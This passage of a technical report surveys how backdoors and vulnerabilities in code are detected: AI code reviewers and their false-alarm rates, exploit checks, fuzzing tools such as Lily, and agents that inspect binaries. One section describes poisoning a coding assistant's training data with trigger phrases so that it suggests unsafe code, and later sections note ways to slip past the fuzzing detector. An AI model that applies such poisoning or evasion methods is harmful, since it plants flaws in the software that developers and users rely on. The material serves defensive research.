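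Intent matters more after the team has blocked the change. If the author planted the login, they may have planted something else in the same commit or earlier ones, so the team would need to recheck the author's other work as well as delete the two lines, and perhaps withdraw the author's access. Intent can also affect the decision when a finding is too weak to block a change by itself, since an odd but harmless-looking edit deserves more attention if the team has reason to distrust its author.

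### How a poisoned assistant writes the same flaws

An attacker can be responsible for a flaw even when the developer is honest. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beware What You Autocomplete* using CodeTracer, which traces unsafe code suggestions back to the training examples that caused them.

The attacker first publishes code that pairs a trigger, such as a certain phrase, with an unsafe coding practice, and makes the repository look popular. A company then collects that code to fine-tune, or further train, a coding assistant. The assistant learns to write normal code until a developer's file contains the trigger, and then to suggest the unsafe version. For most of the attacks, Gao and colleagues used only 20 poisoned examples alongside 80,000 clean ones.

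Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* describes tests of three types of flaw. The assistant could build a web page from untrusted input, disable certificate checks, or make a network service listen on all of the machine's network connections, including ones that outsiders can reach. In one example, the assistant called `Template().render()` to display a page when `render_template()` would have been safe.

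Help Net Security points out that all three flaws are also common in ordinary code, so finding one is not evidence of poisoning. The developer who accepted the suggestion wouldn't know whether it came from poisoning either. The experiments used CodeGen, an older model that completes code as a developer types, so they don't show how often today's agents have such triggers.

### Testing a model on code before and after a fix

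A test for false alarms needs code known to be harmless. Researchers often take a function with a known vulnerability and the version in which developers fixed it, then show a model each version separately. A good reviewer flags only the vulnerable version. A reviewer that reacts to surface features, such as any copying of data in memory, will flag both.

*Trusting the Tool* credits Risse and Böhme with showing that leading detectors of their time could not tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. The PrimeVul dataset then made this comparison a standard measure.

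False alarms drew wider attention in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Security researcher Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that the company had not disclosed how often the model raised false alarms. Citing independent researchers who had examined similar models, they wrote in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that AI that detects nearly every real bug also reports plausible but imaginary vulnerabilities in patched code.

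They did not name the researchers, but the description matches a test that Fort had published eight days earlier in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* also lists Schneier among the experts who quoted Fort's article.

Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, tested seven models on one function from the FreeBSD operating system, before and after it was patched. The original function copied network data into a fixed space in memory without checking that the data would fit, and the patch added the check. Each model examined both versions, usually three times each. The models found the flaw in all 20 runs on the original function but also reported a vulnerability in 13 of the 19 runs on the patched one. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The usual mistake was to claim that a negative length could pass the new check, although the program stores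 the length as a type of number that cannot be negative.

This is thin evidence for a general claim because it covers one bug and mostly small models, and the prompts gave hints about the code. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) shows how much detection depended on isolating the function. Semgrep gave five models the whole FreeBSD file, and they named the right function as the main problem in only two of 40 runs. When the test's three leading commercial models received the function alone, they identified it in all 24 runs. Both AISLE and Semgrep sell security tools.

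### Larger tests of the same kind

A larger test supports what Schneier said about patched code. *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026) used 435 pairs of C functions from PrimeVul. Walker had Claude Opus 4.6 list the flaws in each function under four sets of instructions and took the median of three runs.

| What the model had to do | Known flaw found | Patched functions flagged | Vulnerable version flagged and patched version passed |
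|---|---|---|---|
| List flaws | 27.1% | 52.4% | 13.6% |
| Add limited evidence | 25.1% | 36.6% | 19.3% |
| Add a detailed justification | 27.6% | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| Add a detailed justification and consult a second agent | 28.5% | 43.2% | 23.2% |

With the simplest instructions, the model reported at least one flaw in 63.4% of the vulnerable functions and 52.4% of the patched ones. An alarm was only about 1.2 times as likely on a vulnerable function as on a patched one, which makes it almost useless as a warning. Asking the model for limited evidence removed nearly a third of the alarms on patched code and lowered detection by two percentage points.

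Some patched functions may contain other flaws, so these figures are upper limits on the false alarm rate. But in 16% to 27% of the pairs, the model reported something in the patched version that it had not reported in the original. Walker considers it implausible that so many fixes introduced new flaws.

Results also varied between runs. With the second agent, the model judged both versions as expected in at least one of three runs for 175 pairs, but in all three for only 49. A team that reruns a review until it finds no problems will therefore sometimes get a pass by chance.

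Other models have done worse. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), four off-the-shelf models each told the two versions apart in less than 6% of pairs. With a neutral prompt, most of the models Mitropoulos and colleagues tested flagged patched files nearly as often as vulnerable ones.

### The AWS benchmark

*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, presents a larger test of newer models called the Deception Benchmark. It contains 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages. AWS scored the models on 9,695 of them, about half of which are vulnerable. The safe samples look dangerous, but something in the code or its surroundings prevents an attack.

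In 6,988 of the scored samples, the safe and vulnerable versions differ by a small fix. In the other 2,707, the code is identical and only its surrounding context differs. For example, a program might connect to any address a visitor supplies, while a network rule blocks the dangerous addresses. Models often ignored such rules even when they were next to the code. A reviewer given only a diff might not see them at all.

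AWS tested 12 models with a plain prompt and another that asked for proof of an exploit. Each model answered in a single pass, so nobody ran the exploits.

| Model | False alarm rate, plain | Miss rate, plain | False alarm rate, exploit requested | Miss rate, exploit requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
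| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |

With the plain prompt, Haiku 4.5 missed almost no vulnerabilities because it flagged nearly everything as vulnerable. The same model missed between a third and nearly half of the PRWeaver attacks that were submitted alone.

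With the plain prompt, Opus 5 did far better than older models but still flagged two in five safe samples. AWS sets 10% as the maximum acceptable level for both error rates, and none of the 24 combinations of model and prompt met that standard.

Precision with the plain prompt ranged from 52% to 71%. Opus 5's precision would fall from 71% to about 2% if the base rate were one in 100 instead of one in two.

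But ordinary code should produce fewer false alarms than this benchmark. AWS kept a candidate sample only if leading models did not find it easy, then made the samples harder and repeated the process. The benchmark's false alarms therefore come from safe code chosen to fool a model. Datadog's 0.03% false alarm rate comes from everyday pull requests, and its reviewer looks only for malicious code, a much narrower target than vulnerabilities of every kind.

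The labels look reasonably sound. Several reviewers examined each one independently, and AWS moved disputed samples out of the scored set. A human check of 100 scored samples found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. However, AWS ran the whole evaluation itself, and one of the 12 models was Amazon's.

### False alarms in complete code reviews

Review tools in daily use can choose what to report instead of giving a verdict on every function, and their precision can be much higher. Signal65's *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools* (2026) measured about 96% for both CodeRabbit and Cursor BugBot, the two best of five commercial products. GitHub Copilot produced more than ten times as many incorrect findings as CodeRabbit. These figures cover bugs in general and count findings, so they don't show what share of harmless pull requests a product would flag.

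A tool can have high precision and still have a low detection rate. DeepSource tested several products on 165 real vulnerabilities and scored them using F1, which combines precision and detection rate. CodeRabbit scored 36%, which would mean it detected only about 22% of the vulnerabilities if its precision on this test were also 96%. DeepSource sells a competing product and ranks itself first, so its ranking needs independent confirmation.

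A tool with low precision can still create little work for reviewers if it raises few alarms. CyberScoop reports that Mythos scanned 178,000 lines of curl, a mature program for transferring data, and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Human researchers found that four were either false or had no effect on security. That is a precision of 20%, but only one unhelpful alarm for every 44,500 lines. Curl's developers had already removed many bugs with human and AI help, so few real ones were left. In a newly written commit of the same size, the tool might raise as many false alarms but find more real vulnerabilities.

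### Asking for a working exploit

A model can produce a convincing argument for a flaw that does not exist, as the FreeBSD test showed. A project can test an exploit, which is a working demonstration of the attack. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) says just asking a model whether a vulnerability is real gives very high false alarm rates. He instead has the model supply evidence, which he checks with ordinary software.

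For example, a tester could put a random string, called a canary, in a file that only an administrator can open. If an agent without administrator rights returns the string, it has bypassed the protection. The checking program only compares two strings, so a persuasive explanation cannot change the result.

In a code review, the project should run the exploit on the program before and after the change, as Wang and colleagues did when they checked the PRWeaver attacks. For the web shop, the exploit is a login attempt as "qa". The old version rejects it and the new one opens an administrator session, which shows that the commit introduced the flaw. If the exploit works on both versions, the flaw may be real, but it predates the commit.

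The same requirement also removes some correct findings. AWS measured this trade-off in a test where models only had to describe the exploit. Compared with the plain prompt, this requirement cut GPT-5.4's false alarms from 81 to 10 per 100 safe samples, but it also cut correct findings from about 98 to 66 per 100 vulnerable samples.

Some of the lost findings are too hard for the model to exploit, a limit that Semgrep also notes. Others need conditions that the test environment lacks. For example, demonstrating a disabled certificate check requires an impostor server with an invalid certificate, because a test against the genuine server succeeds whether or not the program checks. Schneier (2026), writing with Barath Raghavan, adds that flaws in large cloud systems can be easy to find in the code but hard to reproduce, because thousands of services interact.

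A planted backdoor can be harder to demonstrate than an accidental one. Anyone reading the web shop's code can see the password. If the code contained only a hash, a scrambled form from which the password is impractical to recover, a reviewer could see the secret login but not use it. The project can still test the finding by replacing the hash with that of a known password in a private copy of the program.

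A removed check may also not be exploitable yet. If the two halves of the invoice example arrived in separate pull requests, nobody could exploit the first half alone. A reviewer that required an exploit would drop the finding when the team could most easily stop the attack.

Code can also be safe only by luck. Fort gave more than 25 models a short Java program that seemed to put a visitor's text into a database query. The program actually used the same fixed word every time because of how it handled a list. Many models wrongly flagged it as exploitable. OpenAI's o3 correctly labeled it safe but warned that one small rewrite could make it vulnerable. Requiring models to provide an exploit with each report would remove the false alarms, but it would also remove o3's useful warning.

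A failed exploit attempt is weak evidence that code is safe. AWS points out that a successful attack proves a vulnerability is real, while no equivalent test proves that code is safe. A project can use working exploits to confirm findings and give the rest lower priority, but a person should still read unproven findings about logins, permissions, stored secrets or certificate checks before anyone closes them.

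## Checking the built program as well as the source

Running an exploit tests a suspicion that a reviewer already has. To search for backdoors that nobody suspects, a project can run the built program on many inputs or have an AI agent inspect its machine code. Both methods can catch malicious code that never appears in a diff.

### What a diff leaves out

A compiler turns source code into machine code, and the finished program usually relies on libraries from other projects. Malicious code can therefore get into a program without appearing in the project's own diffs, as happened with the altered vsFTPd download and OpenSSH's use of XZ Utils. Kokkonis and colleagues describe an attack similar to the vsFTPd one, in which attackers replaced the official release of ProFTPD, another file server.

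A large AI-generated commit can also bring in outside code. If an agent raises a library's version number, the diff may show one changed line, while the built program gains thousands of lines that nobody on the project has read.

With reproducible builds, several people independently build the program from the same source and check that the results are identical, bit for bit. A difference can reveal tampering during the build or distribution. But a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so a backdoor in the source or in a dependency would go undetected.

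### How Lily searches for a backdoor

Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily, a tool that relies on the widely used fuzzer AFL++ and uses no language model. AFL++ makes small random changes to an input, runs the program and tracks which parts of the code run. It keeps any input that reaches new code and makes further changes to it.

A fuzzer can discover a password it has never seen by finding it one character at a time. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier tool for auditing existing programs, gives the example of a version of Sudo that accepts the password "let_me_in" from anyone. Guessing all nine characters together could take 256^9 attempts, or about 5 × 10^21. Modern fuzzers can split the comparison into single characters, so each correct character counts as progress. Trying every value for one character at a time takes at most 256 × 9 attempts, or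 2,304.

Ordinary fuzzers look mainly for crashes, which a well-written backdoor doesn't cause. Lily instead monitors system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file, use the network or start another program. For each input, Lily records a profile of which types of system call occurred, but not their order, number or details.

Lily checks a change in five steps:

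1. Before the change arrives, Lily fuzzes the existing version and saves the inputs that reached new code.
2. It runs those saved inputs on the new version. The resulting profiles count as normal behaviour.
3. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and records the profile of each input that AFL++ keeps.
4. If a profile exactly matches a normal one, Lily labels the input safe. Otherwise, it runs the same input on the old version.
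5. If the old version produces the same profile, Lily also labels the input safe. If it doesn't, Lily raises an alarm.

Lily therefore raises an alarm only when behaviour is both unusual for the new version and absent from the old one. Suppose an honest commit makes the program write to a log every time it runs. That behaviour is new, but the saved inputs trigger it too, so Lily treats it as normal. If the fuzzer reaches a rare error routine that predates the commit, the old version will behave the same way, so Lily won't raise an alarm.

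Kokkonis and colleagues measured how much each condition contributes by running Lily with only one of them.

| Lily raises an alarm if the behaviour is | False alarm rate, commits | False alarm rate, releases |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| Absent from the old version | 10% | 58% |
| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Checking only for new behaviour works especially badly on releases because months of legitimate work add many new behaviours at once. A large commit from an AI agent is likely to cause the same problem.

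### From 1,407 changed lines to seven

Lily also looks for the lines responsible for an alarm. It records which changed lines ran on the suspicious input, then uses a debugger to stop the program at each suspicious system call and trace back to the code that made the call. Lily reports any lines that appear in both sets, along with the input that caused the alarm.

For vsFTPd, the fuzzer eventually produced a username containing ":)". The infected program then made a combination of system calls that none of the saved inputs had caused, and the clean release did not do so when given the same username. Of the 1,407 changed lines, Lily's report highlighted seven, all in one new function, that wait for a network connection and then start a shell. A maintainer could recognise the backdoor from those lines and confirm it by entering the username.

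### Detection and false alarm rates

The test used 13 programs, each with a backdoor. Three of the backdoors came from the real attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and the other ten were artificial. Lily examined 13 backdoored commits, 432 clean commits, 50 clean releases and 50 backdoored versions of those releases. Fuzzing is partly random, so Kokkonis and colleagues ran Lily 20 times on each change, with the computing power of an ordinary CI machine.

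Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on commits and 83% of runs on releases. Rates for individual programs ranged from 65% to 100% on commits and from 39% to 100% on releases.

Each backdoored release contained the backdoor along with all the ordinary changes between two versions, so these tests are unusually relevant to very large commits. The table gives averages for six of the 13 cases, including two backdoors in PHP.

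| Program | Lines in the release diff | Lines in Lily's report | Runs that detected the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| vsFTPd | 1,589 | 6 | 100% |
| libpng (image library) | 34,113 | 4 | 39% |
| ProFTPD | 120,944 | 12 | 43% |
| SQLite3 (database) | 345,731 | 3 | 99% |
| PHP, artificial backdoor | 1,995,128 | 5 | 100% |
| PHP, 2021 attack | 2,144,179 | 11 | 76% |

Lily runs the program instead of reading the changes, so its detection rate did not fall steadily as diffs got larger. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute the low rates for libpng and ProFTPD to old test harnesses, the small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs to the software.

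False alarms were rare but unevenly spread. Of the 17 false alarms on commits, 12 came from PHP commits that merged large, scattered changes, so the 0.2% average probably understates the rate for large commits. Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from two releases of libsndfile, a sound library. Lily flagged both releases in all 20 runs, so rerunning it would not have removed these false alarms.

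Repeating the check reduces misses. Lily found every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs. If runs are independent, a backdoor that one run detects 65% of the time has an 88% chance of detection in two runs and 96% in three. The false alarm rate on commits would rise to about 0.4% for two runs and 0.6% for three.

The 90% figure comes from only 13 backdoors, however many times Lily ran on each. The selection also favours fuzzing. When Kokkonis and colleagues assembled the collection for their earlier tool, they left out the XZ Utils backdoor because a fuzzer could not trigger it in a reasonable time. An outside researcher planted nine of the ten artificial backdoors, which reduces the risk that the team designed them to suit its own tools.

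### What Lily can miss

A fuzzer can't reveal a backdoor that none of its inputs trigger. ROSA failed to find the backdoor in 24 of its 180 runs, and in all 24 the fuzzer had never triggered it. One of the missed backdoors was in a Belkin router. ROSA missed it in all ten runs with standard starting inputs, but found it in seven of ten runs with starting inputs that targeted web addresses.

Across 337 commits that changed code, Lily's line coverage averaged about 32%. The fuzzer ran all the relevant lines in some commits and few in others, mainly because of differences in the harness. A harness for an image library, for example, may open image files but never call the functions that save them. With modern harnesses, coverage was typically close to complete.

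A new feature from a coding agent may have no fuzzing harness. If the agent writes one in the same commit, it also decides which parts of its own code the fuzzer tests. Maintainers who distrust the agent should have someone else write or check the harness. They can also use the coverage report to list the changed lines that never ran and send them to a human or AI reviewer, because a clean result from Lily provides no evidence about those lines.

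Some triggers are too hard for a fuzzer to find, even with a good harness. The XZ Utils backdoor responded only to data signed with the attacker's private key, which a fuzzer has no realistic chance of guessing. A hashed password, like the one in the previous section, causes a similar problem.

Lily would probably also miss a faulty permission rule. In the invoice example, a customer who downloads someone else's invoice causes the same types of system call as one who downloads their own, so Lily would find a matching normal profile and label the input safe. Lily could miss the secret "qa" login in the web shop for the same reason if the saved inputs include an ordinary administrator login. Many of the attacks that Wang and colleagues planted affect permissions, payments or private data, and some of these may not need unusual system calls either.

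Kokkonis and colleagues accept that a backdoor could in theory produce only normal profiles, but they consider this hard in practice. Several backdoors in their test used only types of system call that the program already made, and Lily still detected them. But those backdoors did something extra, such as running a command or reading files. A missing permission check needs no extra action, because the program already does what the attacker wants for authorised users.

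An attacker could also try to corrupt the saved inputs so that Lily treats a backdoor's behaviour as normal. In a test with 100 corrupted inputs per backdoor, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode discards saved inputs whose profiles differ between the old and new versions. It restored detection to its original levels but raised false alarms to about 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest using this mode on a random sample of changes.

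They also recommend running Lily outside the project's control, because maintainers can often skip CI checks. Lily compares two versions, so it can't find a backdoor that is already in both. A project can use ROSA for a first audit. ROSA takes about an hour and a half on average to find a backdoor, and an expert has to examine about seven suspicious inputs per program, at roughly two minutes each.

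### AI agents that inspect compiled programs

Sometimes only the compiled program is available, for example when a supplier doesn't share its source. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find backdoors in such programs.

The team planted backdoors in open-source network software, including the web server lighttpd and the SSH server Dropbear, compiled it, and removed the debugging information that would have helped an agent work out what each function does. The agents could use Ghidra and Radare2, tools that translate machine code into something closer to source code. Most of the detection tasks required an agent to give the address of the function containing the backdoor. In a few, it received three programs and had to say which ones contained a backdoor.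 Other tasks used clean programs or tested only whether the agent could operate the tools.

The software company Quesma runs the benchmark and publishes its rankings in *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the highest detection rate, 49%, and Quesma lists Opus second. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, detected 46% with no false alarms.

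The ranking gives no false alarm rate for Opus 4.6. In Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, the model was right 75% of the time on average across eight clean-program tasks, which implies a false alarm rate of about 25%. The costs and times below are averages over all 33 tasks and also draw on Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview* and *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh*.

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Cost per run | Time per run |
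|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% | 17% | $0.69 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 25% | $4.29 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, xhigh | 46% | 0% | $1.49 | 29 minutes |

The three-point difference in detection is too small to matter, so GPT-5.2-Codex has the best combined result. It also ranks first on Quesma's overall score, which includes the clean programs and the tool tasks. But its zero false alarms come from eight clean tasks with about three runs each, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 12%.

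Grabowski and colleagues found a false alarm rate of 28% across all the models. They would want a rate below 0.001% for practical malware detection, and they conclude that the approach is not ready for production. If one program in 1,000 contained a backdoor, only about one in 500 of Opus 4.6's alarms would be real.

The rankings include no model newer than GPT-5.4, so they may understate what agents could do by autumn 2026.

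### Where the agents succeeded and failed

In one successful run, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in lighttpd within five minutes. After a search for suspicious text produced nothing, the agent listed the functions that each of the server's 26 libraries imported and noticed a function that runs shell commands. It traced the call to another function, which took a command from an undocumented part of a web request and ran it. That function's name was still visible in the library and mentioned a "debug header", which the agent treated as another sign of a backdoor.

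The code planted in dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, took text from a network message and ran it as a command. Opus 4.6 found the command but assumed it belonged to a legitimate dnsmasq feature and didn't check where the text came from. The AI reviewer in PRWeaver's "trust this browser" case made a similar mistake, even though it had the source code.

Models were particularly inconsistent at detecting altered login checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview failed all three such tasks in Dropbear, although it did well on hidden commands in dnsmasq. In one of the three, the planted code also removed the log message about wrong passwords. According to Quesma, GPT-5.3-Codex found that backdoor in every run at its xhigh setting, while several other models never found it.

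Opus 4.6 found two of the three altered logins in 67% of runs and the third in none. But it reported a backdoor in every run on one clean copy of Dropbear and in two-thirds of runs on another. A report from Opus 4.6 of a backdoor in Dropbear is therefore almost no evidence that one exists until someone has checked the function it identifies.

A low false alarm rate can be just as misleading. In Quesma's *Dropbear Clean Binary Authentication Check*, GPT-5.4 at its default setting got a perfect score on one of these clean programs in about a minute. The same configuration detected only 2% of the planted backdoors, so it rarely reported anything.

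### What BinaryAudit implies for source review

The 49% is not an estimate of how often Opus 4.6 would find the same backdoors in source code. Compiling removes most names and comments and can rearrange the code, so an agent may spend much of its effort working out what each function does. The agent also has to search the whole program, while a reviewer with a diff knows which lines are new.

In other ways BinaryAudit was easier than code review. The agents knew they were looking for a backdoor, and no author supplied a reassuring description. Grabowski and colleagues did little to disguise the backdoor code and say a skilled human analyst could spot it fairly easily. Nobody can say which task is harder overall without testing the same backdoors in both source code and compiled programs.

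The failures may still be relevant to source review. Having the source would not by itself have made Opus 4.6 check where the dnsmasq command came from. Agents also wasted their context windows on harmless libraries while the backdoor was elsewhere in the program, which could happen in a large repository too.

When a project has its own source, inspecting machine code is mainly useful for checking releases and precompiled libraries. Even for this, the tools are limited. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load Caddy, a web server written in Go, and still gave incorrect results, so the team left Go programs out of the benchmark.

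### Rule-based scanners

Rule-based scanners are static analysers that compare code with a fixed list of rules. They are fast and generally produce the same results each time, but whether they detect an attack depends on whether their rules match it.

GuardDog, one of the better scanners for malicious packages, can follow data through a program and flag code that reads sensitive information and sends it over the network. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), it detected 90% of 6,420 malicious package versions with a precision of 97%, which implies a false alarm rate of about 2.5% on the 7,288 harmless packages. Another scanner, Packj, detected nearly 99% in its static mode but wrongly flagged 6,234 of the harmless packages.

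In *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), GuardDog's detection rate fell from 94% to 68% on more recent malicious Python packages. In *CHASE* (2026), GuardDog wrongly flagged 206 of about 2,500 packages, largely because they started other, harmless programs. A large commit may also start harmless programs in many places.

These packages are often malicious throughout, which makes them easier to recognise than a few bad lines in a working product. A scanner called STRINGER searches compiled programs for text that could be part of a backdoor's trigger. It found only four of the 17 backdoors in ROSA's test and left an average of 308 pieces of text for an expert to check.

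General security scanners can miss ordinary flaws too. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran Semgrep's free rules on four WordPress plugins with known vulnerabilities. Semgrep reported 19 other issues but missed all the known vulnerabilities, while a language model found three of the four. Custom rules might have caught more, and four plugins are a very small sample.

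### Which backdoors each method can see

The table combines the test results with inferences from how each method works. "Can see" means the method has access to the evidence, not that it will reliably report the backdoor.

| Kind of backdoor | AI reviewer reading the diff | Rule-based scanner | Lily | AI agent inspecting the compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret input that opens a shell | Can see it | Can flag the command, along with harmless uses | Can detect it if the fuzzer finds the input | Can see it; results vary widely |
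| Hard-coded password | Can see it | Can flag it if a rule matches | Can detect it if the login causes unusual system calls | Can see it, unless the program stores only a hash |
| Loosened permission check | Can see the edit, but may need code outside the diff | Unlikely to flag it without a custom rule | Misses it if the system calls look normal | Can see it, but has no old version for comparison |
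| Trigger that requires a private key | Can see the code that checks the key | Can flag it only if a rule matches | Very unlikely to trigger it | Can see the code that checks the key |
| Code added only to the finished release | Cannot see it | Can see it only by scanning the release | Can detect it by comparing releases | Can see it |
| Backdoor in a dependency | Usually sees only a new version number | Can see it only by scanning the dependency | Can detect it by comparing builds with the old and new dependency | Can see it if the inspection includes the library |

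## Testing a reviewer and deciding what may merge

No single method can detect every kind of backdoor, so a team has to combine several and know how often each one fails on the team's own code. Published rates vary too much to predict this. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* tested eight current models on 265 real changes that contained a vulnerability, from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Detection rates ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 detected between 74% and 76%, too close to Grok 4.6's rate to rank the four models.

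That benchmark, called SecPRBench, contains honest mistakes in C, C++ and Rust, and none of its changes exceeds 2,000 lines. A team that maintains a web shop in Python, or whose agents submit 10,000-line commits, needs its own test.

### Building the test cases

A team can start by putting security flaws it has already fixed back into an isolated copy of the repository, either by reversing each fix or by replaying the original change that introduced the flaw. Reversing a fix is quick, but the resulting diff contains little except the flaw. The original change makes for a more realistic review because it also contains unrelated work, but finding such changes takes much longer. SecPRBench began with more than 7,000 records of security problems, some of them duplicates, and ended with 265 cases.

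Most past flaws will be accidental, so the test also needs some backdoors, such as an undocumented login or an altered build step. Simple ones, or copies of publicly documented attacks, are enough. The team should report results for backdoors and accidental flaws separately, because a reviewer can be good at finding one and poor at finding the other.

The copy should have no connection to the live project, so that nobody can release a planted flaw by accident. The reviewer should have no access to the Git history or the web, where it could look up the fix. A model may still have learned about a public flaw during training. In SecPRBench, four of the five models that could be compared did worse on flaws fixed after their training data ended, by 7 to 10 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically clear. Using flaws that the company never published avoids this problem.

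The team then confirms that each flaw is real by running the same exploit on the version before the change, the changed version and a repaired version. The exploit should succeed only on the changed version. Automatic checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 of the 265 SecPRBench cases. People had to judge the other 48, some of which depended on the exact timing of events.

Each flaw also needs a benign control, the same change with the flaw repaired. For the web shop with the secret "qa" login, the planted version would add the login along with 4,000 lines of tests. The control would add the same tests but keep the account in a test database. A reviewer that flags every large change to login code would wrongly flag the control.

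To measure the effect of size, the team places the same flaw and its control in changes of different sizes, such as 200, 2,000 and 10,000 lines. The team can take the extra lines from harmless changes in the project's history, as Wang and colleagues did, provided those lines don't alter the result of the exploit. Some of the large changes should instead implement a single feature, as a coding agent's commit usually does.

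Detection also depends on how many files the flaw involves. In SecPRBench, the models found 69.6% of flaws that a reviewer could explain from one file, but 38.5% of those that involved five or more. The gap remained among diffs of similar size, and detection was only weakly associated with the size of the change. A test made up only of one-file flaws would therefore overstate how well a reviewer detects flaws.

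### Scoring the reports

The team should write an answer key before running any reviewer. For each case, the key should list what triggers the flaw, what an attacker gains, which protection is missing and which nearby problems earn no credit. Chen and colleagues finalized their keys in advance, and under their rules, revising a key cancelled every grade based on it.

A report should count as a detection only if it identifies the real problem, not just the right file. In 68% of the misses in SecPRBench, the model reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. For example, a nine-line change to curl left the program holding a reference to memory that it would later release. Four models called this a memory leak, and the three GPT models called it a logic bug.

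Giving the models credit for location alone would have made the results meaningless, because they reported something in the relevant files in 74.9% of the repaired changes but correctly identified the flaw in only 63.3% of the flawed ones. *Beyond True or False* (2026) also counts a correct "vulnerable" verdict as a miss if the explanation is wrong. Fewer than 30% of the model responses in that study contained correct reasoning about both the vulnerable and the patched version of the same code.

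The simplest fair score is the share of pairs in which the reviewer identifies the flaw in the bad version and raises no alarm on the control. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right, and a reviewer that flags everything gets none. But on a set with equal numbers of good and bad changes, the reviewer that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives it an F1 of 0.67. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports that using F1 instead of the pair score raised results by 0.29 to 0.59 on a 0-to-1 scale, while switching among seven models changed the pair score by no more than 0.18.

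A language model can compare most reports with the key, provided it isn't told which reviewer wrote them. Chen and colleagues used two models as graders, and people settled their disagreements. The two judges compared for SecPRBench agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. A manual check of 25 disagreements supported the main judge, Claude Opus 5.5, in 21 of them. Opus 5.5 was also one of the models under test, but a team can avoid this overlap by choosing a different judge.

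Each case needs several runs because results vary. When Chen and colleagues reviewed 44 changes twice, the verdict differed in up to 25% of them. If the tool will review each change once in daily use, the detection rate should be averaged over individual runs. Counting a flaw as detected when only one run in three found it would overstate the rate.

### How many cases the test needs

To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer detects more than 95% of planted flaws, a team needs to test it on 59 planted changes and have it catch all 59. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of detecting n flaws in a row would be 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59.

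The calculation for false alarms is the same. To show a rate below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 clean changes with no alarm, because 0.999^3,000 is just under 5%. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 4,700 changes.

A test that allows no misses will often fail a good reviewer. A reviewer with a true detection rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of finding all 59 flaws. A larger test can allow a few misses and still support the same claim.

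| Misses allowed | Planted changes needed to show detection above 95% | Chance that a reviewer with a true rate of 99% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 5 | 208 | 98% |

PRWeaver includes 208 attacks, and its best system missed about 44 of them. A reviewer with Grok 4.6's 78.1% detection rate would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding 59 flaws in a row. On present evidence, a team that demands 95% detection of every kind of flaw will probably find no AI reviewer that passes. The team can still use the test to learn what a reviewer detects and how much other checks have to cover.

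Each of the 59 cases must contain a different flaw. Running the reviewer 20 times on each of three flaws produces 60 results, but they show only how it handles those three. A claim about a particular size of change or type of backdoor also needs its own 59 cases.

Clean changes can come from ordinary work, with the reviewer running but unable to block anything, as in Datadog's trial. A company with 10,000 changes a week collects 3,000 in about two days. A project with 100 a week needs seven months, but it can instead run the reviewer on changes it merged years ago. Someone has to check every alarm, since one may be real. The paired controls can't replace these changes, because even 59 controls without an alarm show only that the false alarm rate is below about 5%.

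### A worked example with misses

Imagine that a team plants 100 flaws in 200-line changes and the reviewer misses eight, a miss rate of 8%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates compatible with that result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed miss rate (0.08), n is the number of planted changes (100), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The resulting range for the miss rate is 4.1% to 15.0%, so the true detection rate is probably between 85% and 96%. The team can't claim a 95% detection rate, but it can't rule one out.

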